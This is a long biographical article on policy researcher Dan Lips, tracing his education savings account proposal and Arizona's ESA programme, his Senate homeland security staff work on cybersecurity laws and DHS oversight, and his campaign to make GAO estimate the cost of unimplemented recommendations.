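# Dan Lips: a career in education, homeland security and technology policy

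## School choice research and the FBI, 2000 to 2011

Dan Lips is an American policy researcher who has worked on school choice, homeland security and technology policy. He is a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a technology policy organisation called Lincoln Network until 2023. He spent the first ten years of his career at think tanks, working mostly on education, then worked briefly at the FBI before joining the staff of a Senate committee in 2011.

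A think tank researches public policy and tries to persuade lawmakers and officials to adopt its proposals. Congressional committee staff work for the elected members, drafting bills, preparing hearings and carrying out investigations. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is a nonpartisan agency that audits federal programmes for Congress and recommends changes. Lips asked Congress to commission a GAO study in 2007, long before oversight became his main subject.

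### Princeton and the think tanks

Lips supported school choice by the time he was a politics student close to graduation. In *Leveling the playing field of public education with vouchers* (2000), a column for The Daily Princetonian, he called public education a government monopoly with no incentive to improve. He wanted states to offer every family a voucher, a grant of public money towards private school tuition, and thought $3,000 would be enough. He pointed to the Children's Scholarship Fund, a charity that had offered poor families part of the cost of a private school and received over 1.25 million applications, even though parents had to pay about $1,000 themselves.

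That demand also led him to write his senior thesis on whether school vouchers were constitutional, according to his biography at the Foundation for Research on Equal Opportunity (FREOPP), a think tank where he holds a second fellowship. The Supreme Court did not settle that question under the federal Constitution until 2002. Lips later earned a master's degree in statecraft and national security affairs at the Institute of World Politics in Washington, with a thesis on Cold War public diplomacy, according to the National Endowment for Democracy. His biographies do not give a date for the degree.

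He began at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, where in May 2001 he co-wrote a paper proposing a $500 federal tax credit for education. From 2002 to 2004 he ran the Arizona Dream Foundation, a non-profit that promoted school choice. According to an old biography at Townhall, he was a founder and its president. In a short history for the education blog redefinED, Lips (2019) describes a project in Arizona in the same years for another non-profit, Children First America. This was presumably the same work.

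In December 2003, the Goldwater Institute, a think tank in Arizona, published Lips's survey of parents with tuition scholarships. It published his best-known paper in 2005. By June 2006, when he published *Education Savings Accounts: Giving Families Ownership in Education*, he was writing for the Heritage Foundation, a large conservative think tank in Washington. He was an education analyst there in 2007, later became a senior policy analyst, and left around mid-2010. From 2007 to 2012, he also sat on the D.C. Advisory Committee to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights.

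### The 2005 paper on education savings accounts

School choice advocates in the early 2000s argued among themselves about vouchers and tax credits. Under a scholarship tax credit, a taxpayer gives money to a scholarship fund and subtracts the gift from their tax bill. Arizona had offered one since 1997, and Lips spent part of his time there trying to get people to use it. Lips recalls that this was hard because the average Arizonan owed so little state income tax. He concluded that credits would never bring widespread choice to poor families. Vouchers gave those families real purchasing power, but voters in California and Michigan had rejected them in 2000, and many state constitutions were an obstacle.

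In *Education Savings Accounts*, Lips proposed another option for Arizona, modeled on health savings accounts. A patient with a high-deductible insurance plan owns such an account, pays routine bills from it and keeps whatever is left, which gives the patient a reason to care about prices. Under Lips's proposal, the state would deposit a child's share of public funding in a similar account, and the parents would spend it on a private, charter or public school, or on tutoring. They could invest the remainder and use it later for college or job training.

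The account differs from a voucher mainly in letting parents keep leftover money. A voucher is typically a lump sum for tuition, and a school has no reason to charge less than its face value because parents cannot keep the difference. Unlike a tax credit, the account does not depend on donations.

Lips assumed account deposits of about $3,500 a year for an Arizona child up to eighth grade and $4,500 a year in high school. The average private school in the state charged about $3,700 for the younger grades and $5,500 for high school. On these figures, a family with one child paying average tuition from first grade would be $200 short each year for eight years and $1,000 short each year for four, or $5,600 in all. Unlike a $3,500 voucher, the account would give the parents a reason to look for a cheaper school. If they found an elementary school that charged $3,000, they would save $500 a year,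 and after eight years the account would hold $4,000 before any investment return, enough to cover the $1,000 shortfall in each year of high school.

Lips wanted Congress to convert federal money too, though the amount per child was small. The $13.3 billion in grants from Title I, the main federal programme for schools with many poor pupils, would have come to about $475 for each of roughly 28 million low-income children.

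### From the paper to Arizona's law

The legal obstacle was the Blaine Amendments, state constitutional clauses that restrict public aid to religious schools. Supporters argue that with an account, the state pays the family, and the family decides whether to spend any of the money at a religious school. Lips's biography at FREOPP credits family ownership with clearing "certain legal hurdles". In *The Way of the Future*, Ladner (2012) proposed such accounts for every American family. A review from the National Education Policy Center (NEPC, 2012) objected that the plan used the accounts to sidestep state constitutions, and called the promised benefits speculative and overstated.

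The 2005 paper does not discuss the Blaine Amendments, but Arizona adopted its idea because the state's courts had ruled school vouchers unconstitutional. Lips, who does not list himself among the designers, says that Matthew Ladner, Clint Bolick, Nick Dranias, Tim Keller and others worked with legislators in 2010 and 2011 on a replacement that could survive in court. The result was the Empowerment Scholarship Account, the first state-funded programme of its kind. According to the Goldwater Institute, state officials deposit money from the school funding formula in an account that parents operate.

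The programme started with 144 participants, according to Stargazer's *How Arizona's ESA program works* (2026). For years it served only particular groups, including children with disabilities and children in foster care. In 2022 the legislature opened it to every school-aged child, and families can now receive up to 90 per cent of the state funding that would otherwise have gone to their public school district, according to Arizona PBS's *Arizona's ESA school voucher program exceeds 100,000 students* (2026). The Arizona Department of Education's *Empowerment Scholarship Account* page listed 108,416 pupils on October 13, 2026, about one in ten of the state's school-age children, though it cautioned that renewals were still changing the total. Other states also adopted such programmes. In 2019 Lips counted five states with them, serving a little over 19,000 pupils in total.

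### Cost and oversight

The programme's cost has grown with enrolment, from $189 million when it opened to everyone to around $1 billion in January 2026, according to the Arizona Capitol Times' *ESA program reaches 100,000 students, costs soar past $1B*. Supporters say the accounts save money because each costs less than a place in a public school. Stargazer (2026), in *Deep Dive*, points out that a lower cost per child does not necessarily save the state an equivalent amount.

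By Lips's own 2005 figures, a younger pupil in a public school drew about $4,300 in state formula money, so the state saved $800 whenever one left with a $3,500 account. But a child already in private school or learning at home drew none of that money, so an account for that child was $3,500 of new spending. On those numbers, the state would break even only if about four in five account holders would otherwise have gone to public school. Lips conceded that the state might face extra costs at first. He wrote that policymakers who worried about this could limit the deposits by income, and he sketched a scale that gave the full amount to families earning under $20,000 and nothing to those earning over $100,000.

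Arizona's universal programme has no such limit. ABC15 reported in 2026 that about a third of the programme's pupils live in ZIP codes where the median household income is above $105,000, compared with a quarter of all children in the state. However, new entrants that year were much closer to the state average.

Critics also object to weak oversight. On December 3, 2026, GAO released *K-12 Education: Accountability Requirements in Selected State Universal School Choice Programs Vary*. According to Focal News' *GAO Report Finds Arizona's ESA Program Lacks 10 of 11 Oversight Standards* (2026), Arizona's programme lacked 10 of the 11 safeguards GAO looked for, including standardised testing, accreditation and financial audits, and did far worse than Florida's or Indiana's. Walker (2026), in *Diamond rings, pools and TVs*, raised the broader concern that private schools receive public money under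 fewer oversight requirements. Researchers have trouble checking much of this because, according to a more recent NEPC review, Arizona law requires the state to collect only "extremely sparse data" on who uses the accounts and what they buy.

Supporters answer that parents provide the oversight. In 2005 Lips called parents the most important accountability mechanism, and warned that compulsory testing and accreditation could raise fees at cheap schools and keep new ones from opening. Tom Horne, the state schools chief, called the growth in enrolment a "remarkable endorsement" in the Arizona Department of Education's *Horne Celebrates 100K ESA Account Milestone, Service and Efficiency Growth* (2026). Growth shows that families want the money, but it is much weaker evidence that they spend it well. Some supporters seem to accept this. In 2026 they gathered signatures for tighter spending controls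 while defending universal eligibility against teachers' unions that wanted income limits, according to O'Shaughnessy's *Petition fight ramps up over $1B Arizona ESA school voucher program* (2026). A court challenge then removed a measure seeking safeguards for the programme from the November ballot, according to Pierog's *Arizona private school voucher program evades ballot reckoning* (2026).

In 2005, Lips accepted more regulation than that argument suggests. He wanted lawmakers to restrict the money to approved education expenses and thought they could require private schools in the programme to publish average test scores.

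### Who gets the credit

FREOPP, which now republishes the 2005 paper, says that Lips proposed the idea first. The strongest support outside his own biographies is an editor's note on the blog redefinED, which calls him the originator of the concept behind Arizona's programme. The blog's executive editor, Ladner, was a friend of Lips and one of the law's designers, so the note is well informed but not disinterested. The Goldwater Institute also dates the idea to 2005 but claims it as its own. Education Next's *On Designing K-12 Education Savings Accounts* begins its account earlier, with remarks that the economist Milton Friedman made in 2003.

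Lips has been fairly open about his predecessors. In an endnote to the 2005 paper, he wrote that it built on work by the Heartland Institute, another think tank, which had been urging reformers since 1992 to include savings accounts in their school choice plans. In 2019 he added that Friedman had suggested splitting a voucher among several providers, and that the professors Coons and Sugarman had imagined something similar in the 1970s, though he says he learned of both only later. It is fairer to credit him with working out how one state could pay for such accounts, six years before that state adopted them, than with inventing them. In 2018 Jimenez-Castellanos, Mathis and Welner, in *The State of Education Savings Account Programs in the United States*, described the accounts as arguably the form of school choice that voucher advocates promoted hardest.

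### Testimony on foster children, 2007

At Heritage, Lips applied school choice to a much smaller group, the more than 500,000 American children in foster care. On June 19, 2007, he testified about these children, and in particular how often they change schools, before a House subcommittee that was looking at young people out of school, out of work or homeless. The transcript is in the House Ways and Means Committee's *Disconnected and Disadvantaged Youth* (2008).

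A child's address usually determines the child's school, so a new foster home often means a new school. In Washington, 40 per cent of foster children had lived in four or more placements. *Improving Educational Opportunities for Foster Children* (Lips, 2007) cited a study of the late 1990s in which 42 per cent of children in New York City changed schools within 30 days of entering care. Each move interrupts lessons and separates a child from friends and trusted adults.

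Lips proposed scholarships that would let foster children stay at the same school when they changed homes, or move to a better school. Arizona had passed such a programme in 2006 and was about to give some 500 foster children $5,000 each for private school. Lips asked Congress to have GAO study how often foster children change schools, to let states spend federal foster care grants on scholarships for younger children (the existing education vouchers started at age 16), and to offer scholarships to foster children in Washington, D.C.

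The problem he described is well documented, but paying for private school addresses only part of it. Lips ended his written testimony by quoting Lisa Dickson, a former foster child who had attended five high schools and wished she had attended only one. She did not know whether she would have chosen a private school. The right to stay in one school, with transportation to it, might help a child like her as much as a scholarship.

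That December, Michele Bachmann, a Minnesota Republican who had testified at the same hearing about raising 23 foster children, introduced a bill similar to Lips's second request. It would have let states use the federal grants for private tuition at any age and for transport to public schools. The House referred it to committee, and ProPublica lists no further action. Arizona's foster children lost their vouchers when the courts ruled against the state's programme, but later became eligible for the savings accounts.

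### The FBI

Lips left Heritage around mid-2010 and joined the Senate committee's staff in 2011, so his time at the FBI probably lasted little more than a year. Little about it is public. The National Endowment for Democracy gives his title as intelligence analyst, and FAI says he focused on cybersecurity and intelligence. The Federalist Society mentions the job in one short sentence, and FREOPP's much longer biography omits it. None of these sources names an office, case or piece of work, which is not surprising for an intelligence analyst. His master's degree in national security fits the change of field, but without a date for the degree, it is unclear whether it led to the job or came after it.

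## Senate homeland security staff, 2011 to 2019

Lips joined the staff of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs in 2011 and stayed for eight years. The committee writes laws on homeland security and oversees the rest of the federal government, so its agenda is unusually broad. At one meeting in June 2014, it approved a computer security bill and a nominee to head the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies, according to the committee's *Committee Reports Legislation and Nomination*.

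Lips also worked for the committee's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which conducts long inquiries into waste, fraud and mismanagement and can subpoena witnesses and records. His biographies don't give dates, but the most likely years are 2011 and 2012, when the subcommittee's senior Republican was Tom Coburn of Oklahoma, who became Lips's boss on the full committee.

### Posts under Coburn and Johnson

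Democrats controlled the Senate for Lips's first four years there, so he worked for the minority. Minority staff can request documents, question officials and publish reports, but the chairman decides which hearings to hold and which bills come to a vote. Coburn was the committee's ranking member, its senior minority senator, in 2013 and 2014. A Senate hearing record from those years lists Lips as "Minority Director of Homeland Security".

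In January 2015 the Republicans took control of the Senate. Coburn retired, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin became chairman, and Lips moved to the majority staff. Keith Ashdown, who had run Coburn's minority staff, also stayed and was running the majority staff by October 2015, according to *Threats to the Homeland* (2016), the committee's record of that month's hearing.

Lips's biographies give different titles for him under Johnson. FREOPP calls him the committee's policy director from 2015 to 2019, while Lincoln Network (2019), announcing that it had hired him, called him the majority staff's "homeland security policy director". The committee's record of a September 2017 hearing, *Threats to the Homeland* (2019), lists "Daniel P. Lips, Policy Director", just below the staff director and the chief counsel. This confirms the title for 2017, but only FREOPP dates it to 2015. The longer title may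 describe an earlier post or combine his jobs under the two senators. He was not the director of homeland security by September 2016, when the committee's hearing record (2016) listed David Luckey under that title.

At the 2017 hearing, Claire McCaskill of Missouri, by then the committee's senior Democrat, complained that it had held several hearings on the Islamic State and none on domestic terrorism. Citing GAO, she said that white supremacists and other anti-government extremists had carried out 62 attacks since September 11, 2001, killing 106 people, while Islamist extremists had carried out 23 attacks and killed a similar number. The chairman was responsible for the agenda, and Lips advised on it as the majority staff's policy director, but the hearing record does not show what he had recommended.

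### Two cybersecurity laws of 2014

Lips's biographies credit him with bipartisan legislation "to modernize federal information security management" and to authorise the cybersecurity programmes of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), but do not name the laws. The quoted words closely match the title of the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014. The law on DHS's programmes is probably the National Cybersecurity Protection Act of 2014, which Coburn and the committee's Democratic chairman, Tom Carper of Delaware, introduced on the same day as the information security bill. That match is less certain because in 2015, when Lips was on the majority staff, Congress also authorised a DHS system for detecting and blocking attacks on agency networks.

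The Modernization Act updated a 2002 law under which OMB supervised the security of agencies' computers. OMB had since passed much of the daily work to DHS, and the new act wrote that arrangement into law. OMB sets the policies and oversees compliance, and each agency's chief information officer got a stronger role, as described in Defense Daily's *Senate Passes Bill to Update Federal Information Security*. DHS helps agencies carry out the policies and can issue "binding operational directives", which civilian agencies must follow. These directives don't apply to military and intelligence systems.

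DHS used it in September 2017 to order agencies to remove software made by Kaspersky Lab, a Russian company. McCaskill mentioned the order at that month's hearing and said the company had ties to Russian intelligence.

The act also changed what agencies must report. They must notify Congress of a major security incident within seven days of having good reason to believe it has occurred, and report each year on their security programmes. The sponsors wanted less routine paperwork in exchange. The committee's *Senate Approves Bill to Address Cyber Attacks on Federal Agencies* described the existing security reviews as "paperwork-heavy" and promised more attention to data breaches.

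U.S. Congress' *National Cybersecurity Protection Act of 2014* (2014) mostly concerned an existing office at DHS, the National Cybersecurity and Communications Integration Center. Government agencies and private companies use the centre to exchange warnings about attacks, and companies can ask it for technical help. The act gave the centre a basis in statute, listed its functions and required DHS to maintain response plans for attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids. It also required DHS to let the owners of that infrastructure apply for security clearances, which they needed to see classified warnings.

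To find out whether companies were using the centre, Congress required four annual reports on how many outside organisations had asked to join, how long DHS took to answer them and how often security clearances caused delays. GAO had two years to report on whether the centre worked. A separate clause required any agency that discovered a data breach to notify Congress within 30 days and the people affected as quickly as practicable, though officials could delay the notice to individuals for national security or law enforcement reasons.

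The act ruled out any new power for DHS to regulate the cybersecurity of private infrastructure, and companies could decline the department's help or ignore its advice. Together, the two acts let DHS give orders to civilian agencies but not to private companies.

Neither bill met much visible resistance. Carper and Coburn introduced them on June 24, 2014, and the committee approved both by voice vote the next day, according to its *Key Committee Approves Measures to Enhance Nation's Cybersecurity*. When a committee moves that fast, members and their aides have usually settled their disagreements beforehand. President Obama signed both bills on December 18.

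Lips's contribution is hard to measure because staff may draft a bill and negotiate its wording, but only senators can introduce it or vote on it, and the public record carries their names. In the committee's *Senate Approves Bill to Codify National Cybersecurity and Communications Integration Center*, Carper thanked "Dr. Coburn and his staff" for their work on the cyber centre bill. Lips was then the minority's director of homeland security, so he very likely worked on it. Only his biographies make the stronger claim that these laws are among his "legislative accomplishments". The Federalist Society, which publishes one of them, notes that people on its site usually supply their own.

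### Coburn's report on DHS, 2015

Sixteen days after Obama signed the laws strengthening DHS, Coburn published a harsh assessment of the department under his own name as he left the Senate. In *A Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Missions and Performance*, Coburn (2015) concluded that DHS was "not successfully executing any of its five main missions". The National Endowment for Democracy and Lincoln Network both describe Lips as the report's lead staff author. These descriptions come from biographies of him, but the role fits the post he held.

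Congress assembled DHS from parts of 22 agencies after the attacks of September 11, 2001. By 2015 the department had about 240,000 employees and an annual budget of nearly $61 billion, and it had spent about $544 billion since 2003.

Coburn's staff took the five missions from the department's strategic plan and asked whether DHS was accomplishing each one. Most of their evidence came from existing work by GAO, the department's inspector general and the Congressional Research Service, along with committee hearings and press reports. They also analysed internal border security documents, interviewed officials, and surveyed 430 of the regional centres that handle investments under the EB-5 programme, which gives visas to foreigners who invest at least $500,000 in an American business.

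| Mission | Coburn's verdict | Main figures |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing terrorism | The main programmes add little value | Over $38 billion in homeland security grants, with poor tracking of how recipients spent it |
| Securing the borders | Long stretches remain open to illegal entry | 700 miles of the southern border unsecured in 2014; about $5 billion spent on port security |
| Immigration | DHS neither administers nor enforces the law effectively | A chance of removal of about 3 per cent for a person living in the country illegally |
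| Cybersecurity | The strategy is unlikely to stop the most capable attackers | Over $700 million a year |
| Disaster preparedness | Federal money subsidises costs that belong to states, cities and businesses | $14 billion in 2014, about 23 per cent of the department's budget |

The evidence behind these verdicts is uneven. It is strongest where outsiders had examined a particular programme. The National Academies of Sciences found problems with the systems DHS had bought to detect biological and radiological attacks, for example, and DHS stopped deploying new versions. The chemical security programme also looks bad on almost any standard. DHS had spent more than half a billion dollars on it over seven years, and by June 2014 it had not inspected 99 per cent of the facilities the programme was supposed to cover. (The source for this was another of Coburn's own reports, from 2014.)

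Coburn counted a stretch of border as unsecured if DHS had not deployed assets to control it, so the border figure is little guide to how many people crossed there. Some chapters also support a weaker conclusion than the headline. Coburn wrote that it was "unclear" whether DHS's cybersecurity help for companies was worth the money, and that the value of its programmes against chemical, biological and nuclear attack was an open question. A lack of evidence that a programme works is a good reason to audit it, but does not show that it has failed.

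The committee Lips worked for was divided over the value of fusion centres, state-run offices where police and other agencies pool intelligence. In a 2012 report, Democratic and Republican staff of its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations criticised DHS for failing to oversee the centres. Coburn's verdict on counterterrorism, one of the main charges against DHS, relied partly on that report. The full committee had already put out a statement denouncing the report and crediting fusion centres with a "significant role in many recent terrorism cases". Dansky, who worked for the American Civil Liberties Union, described the statement in *Senate Homeland Security Committee Misses the Mark with Statement* (2012) and sided with the subcommittee.

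Coburn praised the DHS secretary, Jeh Johnson, as capable and open with Congress, and wrote that the department's disaster agency had become quicker to respond since Hurricane Katrina in 2005. He blamed Congress for many of the department's problems, saying that too many committees oversaw it and that members protected spending in their own states. He wanted Congress to simplify that oversight, give the secretary more authority, and end the grants for routine local preparedness.

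Coburn argued that DHS spent most of its cybersecurity effort on fixing weaknesses in networks, while skilled attackers kept developing new ways in. He wanted the department to start by securing its own systems and helping OMB supervise other agencies, a role the 2014 Modernization Act had just confirmed. DHS's inspector general had repeatedly found offices in the department that broke federal security rules. Coburn was much more sceptical about DHS's work with private companies, which the National Cybersecurity Protection Act had made permanent the same year.

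The Washington Times (2015) led its coverage of the report with the low chance of deportation and the 700 miles of border. The report also featured on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, according to the Federalist Society's biography. Coburn had pointed out that no bill reauthorising the department had passed since 2002. Congress still had not passed one by September 2017, when Elaine Duke, the acting secretary, asked the committee at a hearing to do so as quickly as possible.

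### The child marriage investigation, 2019

Johnson's staff published *How the U.S. Immigration System Encourages Child Marriages* on January 11, 2019. Lips led the investigation, according to the Federalist Society and *Dan Lips*, a biography from the National Security Institute at George Mason University. Johnson's announcement, in WisPolitics' *U.S. Sen. Johnson* (2019), described a yearlong bipartisan inquiry by his staff and McCaskill's. McCaskill had lost her seat by the time the inquiry was finished, and the findings came out as a majority staff report.

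An American who wants to bring a foreign spouse or fiancé to the country first files a petition with U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services, a part of DHS. The committee asked for data on petitions in which at least one partner was under 18. Over about ten years, the agency had approved more than 8,600. In more than 5,500 of these, an adult was petitioning for a minor, and in 204 both were minors, which leaves roughly 2,900 in which a minor was petitioning for an adult. The foreign partner still needs a visa after the petition is approved, so these are not counts of people who entered the country.

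The younger partner was nearly always a girl. *Requests to bring in child brides OK'd*, an Associated Press story carried by TribLive, reported that the adult was over 40 in 149 cases and over 50 in 28. In 2011 officials approved a 14-year-old's petition for a 48-year-old spouse in Jamaica, and in 2013 they approved a 71-year-old man's petition for his 17-year-old wife in Guatemala.

All of this was legal, because the Immigration and Nationality Act sets no minimum age for either person in such a petition (Euronews, 2019). Johnson called this a loophole, which seems right as a description of the law. But the petitions alone cannot show how many of the marriages were forced, or how many took place because of the visa, so the word "encourages" in the report's title goes somewhat beyond what the data can prove.

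Two months later Johnson introduced a bill with two other Republican senators, Joni Ernst of Iowa and Tom Cotton of Arkansas. It would have refused immigration benefits for a spouse or fiancé if either was under 18, according to the political blog Caffeinated Thoughts. Congress did not pass it. Immigration bills normally go to the Judiciary Committee, so Johnson's committee could expose the problem but was badly placed to fix it. Coburn had complained about this kind of overlap between committees.

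Four years later, after the bill had died, the Tahirih Justice Center, which campaigns against child marriage, used the figures to argue for federal action in its paper *Time to Lead* (2023). According to the paper, more than 300,000 minors probably married inside the United States between 2000 and 2018, so a minimum age for immigration petitions would have dealt with only a small part of the problem.

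### The fellowship and the Internet Security Alliance

Lips was a Penn Kemble Democracy Forum Fellow at the National Endowment for Democracy in 2018 and 2019. The endowment is a private foundation that supports democratic groups abroad, mostly with money from Congress. Its page about him lists him as policy director for the committee's chairman, so he evidently held the fellowship alongside his Senate job. His biographies mention no paper or project from the fellowship.

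Lips left the committee in 2019 and became an assistant vice president at the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group concerned with cybersecurity. He later returned to the committee as a witness. The alliance's board has about 20 members, typically the heads of security at companies in sectors such as banking, defence and healthcare, according to *Larry Clinton*, the alliance's profile of its president. The group argues that cybersecurity depends on economics as well as technology.

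Polit reported in the trade publication MeriTalk that Lips would expand the alliance's work with the National Association of Corporate Directors, which represents company board members, and with its affiliates in Europe and Latin America. He would also work on courses for government and industry and on research into the economics of cybersecurity. Lincoln Network announced on October 21, 2019 that it had hired him, so he spent less than ten months at the alliance.

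## Lincoln Network and the post of head of policy, 2019 to 2023

Garrett Johnson and Aaron Ginn started Lincoln Network in 2014, mainly to hold events that brought together technologists from Silicon Valley and policymakers from Washington. It later added a policy research team and a studio that built software. The studio's products included Schoolahoop, which helps parents find a school, and Project Nickel, which shows what public schools spend.

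Lips joined Lincoln Network in October 2019 as director of cyber and national security policy. He worked in Washington and reported to Zach Graves, the head of policy. In the organization's announcement, Johnson cited Lips's experience in cybersecurity, national security, oversight and education.

Oversight soon became a large part of the job, and his titles changed to match. In May 2021, he introduced himself in *Testimony of Dan Lips to the U.S. House of Representatives* (Lips, 2021) as director of national security and government oversight. Later that year he was vice president for the same subjects. He was also a visiting fellow at FREOPP at the time, according to his biography at Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

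In December 2021, Lincoln Network's *A Letter from Lincoln's Founders Announcing the New Leadership Team* (2021) named Graves to succeed Johnson as executive director. Johnson became chairman of the board. Lips took over Graves's old post in spring 2022, according to *FAI's 2022 Annual Report* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023). He managed the policy research team but continued to publish and testify under his own name.

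### Testimony on state and local cybersecurity, 2021

In 2021 Lips returned to the Senate homeland security committee to testify at a subcommittee hearing on cyber threats to state and local governments. Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, led the hearing. The most urgent threat was ransomware, in which attackers lock an organisation's computers and demand payment to release them. Lips cited an estimate of 65,000 ransomware attacks on American organisations in 2020, more than seven an hour.

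Some committee members wanted a new federal grant programme to help states. Lips thought states should start with the time and money they already had. Much of that time went on paperwork, because the Internal Revenue Service, the Social Security Administration and other federal agencies each had their own rules for protecting data, and some contradicted each other. GAO had found in 2020 that between 49 and 79 per cent of the requirements had conflicting parameters. Oklahoma's chief information officer told Congress that his office spent 10,712 hours on federal compliance in one year, nearly half his team's time. OMB had advised agencies to coordinate their rules, and Lips wanted Congress to pass a law directing OMB to require them to do so.

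For funding, he pointed to the homeland security grants that Coburn had criticised in 2015. DHS was awarding more than $1 billion a year and had just raised the share that states must spend on cybersecurity from 5 to 7.5 per cent. Lips said Congress could set it higher. He also cited an OMB finding that states had not spent $2.7 billion of the $5.3 billion they had received from two of the main grant programmes since 2015. Some of that money may already have been committed to other projects, so the amount states could redirect was probably smaller.

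Lips also wanted the federal government to give clearer cybersecurity advice. The main federal framework contains more than 100 recommendations, a lot for a small town or school district, so he thought the National Institute of Standards and Technology should tell organisations which to do first. He also asked for faster and more useful threat warnings. DHS's information-sharing programmes had suffered from delays, excessive secrecy and low participation by companies.

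His last recommendation was a review of long-term threats and government spending on them. President Biden had proposed $9.4 billion for cybersecurity at civilian agencies and $753 billion for national defence. If senators wanted a new grant programme, Lips said, they should look for savings elsewhere in the budget. He suggested cutting improper payments, which GAO put at $175 billion in fiscal 2019.

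In 2024 Gary Peters, the committee's Democratic chairman, and James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, introduced a bill to harmonise federal cybersecurity regulations. It would create a committee for this at the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. The Foundation for American Innovation presented the bill as progress on what Lips had asked for in 2021. The aim is the same, though Lips had wanted OMB to do the job and was mainly concerned with rules that burden states. Others had asked for harmonisation too. By Lips's own account, the association of state chief information officers had made it a top priority for years.

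### The cost of ignoring GAO

Lips's longest campaign at Lincoln Network was about GAO, which cannot make agencies adopt its recommendations. He set out the argument in an October 2020 report, which Lincoln Network summarised in *How Congress Can Leverage GAO to Expand Taxpayer Savings* (2020).

He began with the value of GAO's work. GAO estimated that it produced more than $1.1 trillion in financial benefits between 1999 and 2019, and at least $57 for each dollar of its budget in every year. But agencies are slow to act on its advice. Of the recommendations GAO made in fiscal 2015, agencies had implemented 21 per cent after one year, 56 per cent after three and 77 per cent after four. In GAO's experience, agencies are less likely to act on a recommendation once it has been open for more than four years.

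Congress could not see what the delays cost, because GAO estimated savings only after an agency had acted. By August 2021, 4,718 recommendations were open. GAO had marked more than 500 as priorities but did not say how much money was at stake in each. Lips wanted the comptroller general, who heads GAO, to give Congress an annual estimate of the cost of leaving recommendations unimplemented. He expected lawmakers to use it to decide which agencies to question, which budgets to cut and which laws to change.

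His old boss, Coburn, had set a precedent. In 2010, the year before Lips joined the committee, Coburn won a 94–0 vote for an amendment requiring GAO to report annually on federal programmes that duplicate each other. By 2023, GAO credited action on those reports with about $600 billion in savings and extra revenue. Lips (2023) added in *Written Testimony for U.S. House of Representatives* that, according to former Coburn aides, GAO had been reluctant to take on the project. Lips took this as a reason to put such requests into law.

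GAO was again reluctant. It gave Lips unpublished data on 1,679 financial benefits it had recorded between 2002 and 2019, which he analysed in Lincoln Network's *Reviewing the Data* (2021). But GAO's chief quality officer told Lincoln Network that estimating future savings was "infeasible", because an agency can carry out a recommendation in several ways and nobody knows in advance what each would cost. Lips replied that GAO could extrapolate from the savings it had already recorded, and two years later GAO did almost exactly that.

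Supporters of the idea were too optimistic about the savings. An article in National Review (2021) put the potential savings at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and suggested that the open recommendations for just two departments, Defense and Health and Human Services, could be worth more than $400 billion. This assumes that open recommendations resemble the successful ones of the past. GAO's past savings came disproportionately from a few very large cases, and most of its recommendations don't save a measurable amount. Many are meant to make a programme safer or better run.

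### The 2022 law

House appropriators took up the proposal in 2021. In the report accompanying a spending bill, they directed GAO to estimate the cost of unimplemented recommendations at each agency.

Graves then took it to the House Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress, a bipartisan panel that could propose reforms but needed other committees to enact them. In *Lincoln Testifies on Modernizing Congressional Oversight and S&T Resources*, Graves (2021) asked for annual cost estimates, deadlines for agencies to carry out recommendations, and a yearly set of legislative options for each committee. On December 8, 2021, the panel endorsed the estimates and the legislative options, according to Lincoln Network's *House Modernization Committee Passes Recommendations to Strengthen and Leverage GAO's Nonpartisan Oversight* (2021), but it did not recommend deadlines.

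The panel's chairman, Derek Kilmer, a Washington Democrat, and its vice chairman, William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, introduced a bill based on these ideas on March 31, 2022. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Improving Government for America's Taxpayers Act* (2022) had ten other sponsors, five from each party. Within days, Lips promoted it in an opinion piece for The Hill, *A bipartisan bill that will save billions* (2022), one of his first publications as head of policy. He wrote that the bill would require GAO to report each year how much the government could save by acting on its priority recommendations.

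The Senate homeland security committee approved its own version by voice vote in May. The House passed the bill on July 12, according to Lincoln Network's *A Bipartisan Vote for Good Government* (2022). In December, Congress included language based on the bill in the annual defence act for fiscal 2023.

The wording was weaker than Lips's description. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Improving Government for America's Taxpayers Act* (2022), the report on the Senate version, lists four requirements. GAO must:

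- collect all its open recommendations to Congress in one annual report, with the time each has been open;
- tell agencies and committees what Congress could do to get priority recommendations implemented;
- make this information public;
- publish "any known costs" of unimplemented priority recommendations, "if applicable".

Under the fourth requirement, GAO does not have to estimate a cost that nobody has worked out, although Lips's original complaint was that these estimates were missing. Congress asked for them separately in the statement accompanying that year's main spending act, giving GAO 180 days to estimate the savings available at each agency.

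### Lips's part in the law

Lincoln Network told its supporters that the act was "based on" Lips's research and Graves's testimony. The congressional record supports part of this claim. The House Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress' *Recommendations to Foster Collaboration and Civility in Congress* (2022) lists Graves as one of six witnesses at an October 2021 hearing, alongside the comptroller general, Gene Dodaro. It also says GAO had no regular report on the estimated cost of unimplemented recommendations, the same gap Lips had identified a year before the hearing. The Senate committee's report names neither Lips nor Lincoln Network.

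The timing is better evidence. Lips published his proposal before either House committee acted on it, and the panel's recommendation on legislative options closely matches the wording of Graves's testimony, so Lincoln Network probably shaped the panel's recommendations. "Based on" overstates the link to the act itself, which left out the estimates central to Lips's research. He may have had more influence on the spending bills, since he had sent testimony every year since 2020 to the House subcommittee responsible for GAO's budget.

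### What GAO reported

GAO's first estimate, published in June 2023, was that implementing all its open recommendations could produce between $92 billion and $182 billion in measurable benefits. In September, Lips told a House subcommittee that the estimate did not fully answer Congress's question. He accepted that it might be impossible to put a dollar value on every recommendation, but thought GAO could at least list them, identify the ones it could value, and give a figure for those.

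In July 2024, GAO (2024) raised the range to between $106 billion and $208 billion, for 5,480 open recommendations. Only about 220 of them, or 4 per cent, were likely to produce measurable financial benefits. GAO gave totals for the government and for selected agencies, with a few large examples, and explained that a lack of data made it difficult to calculate a figure for each recommendation. FAI wrongly told its supporters that GAO had now identified the savings from each recommendation, as Lips wanted.

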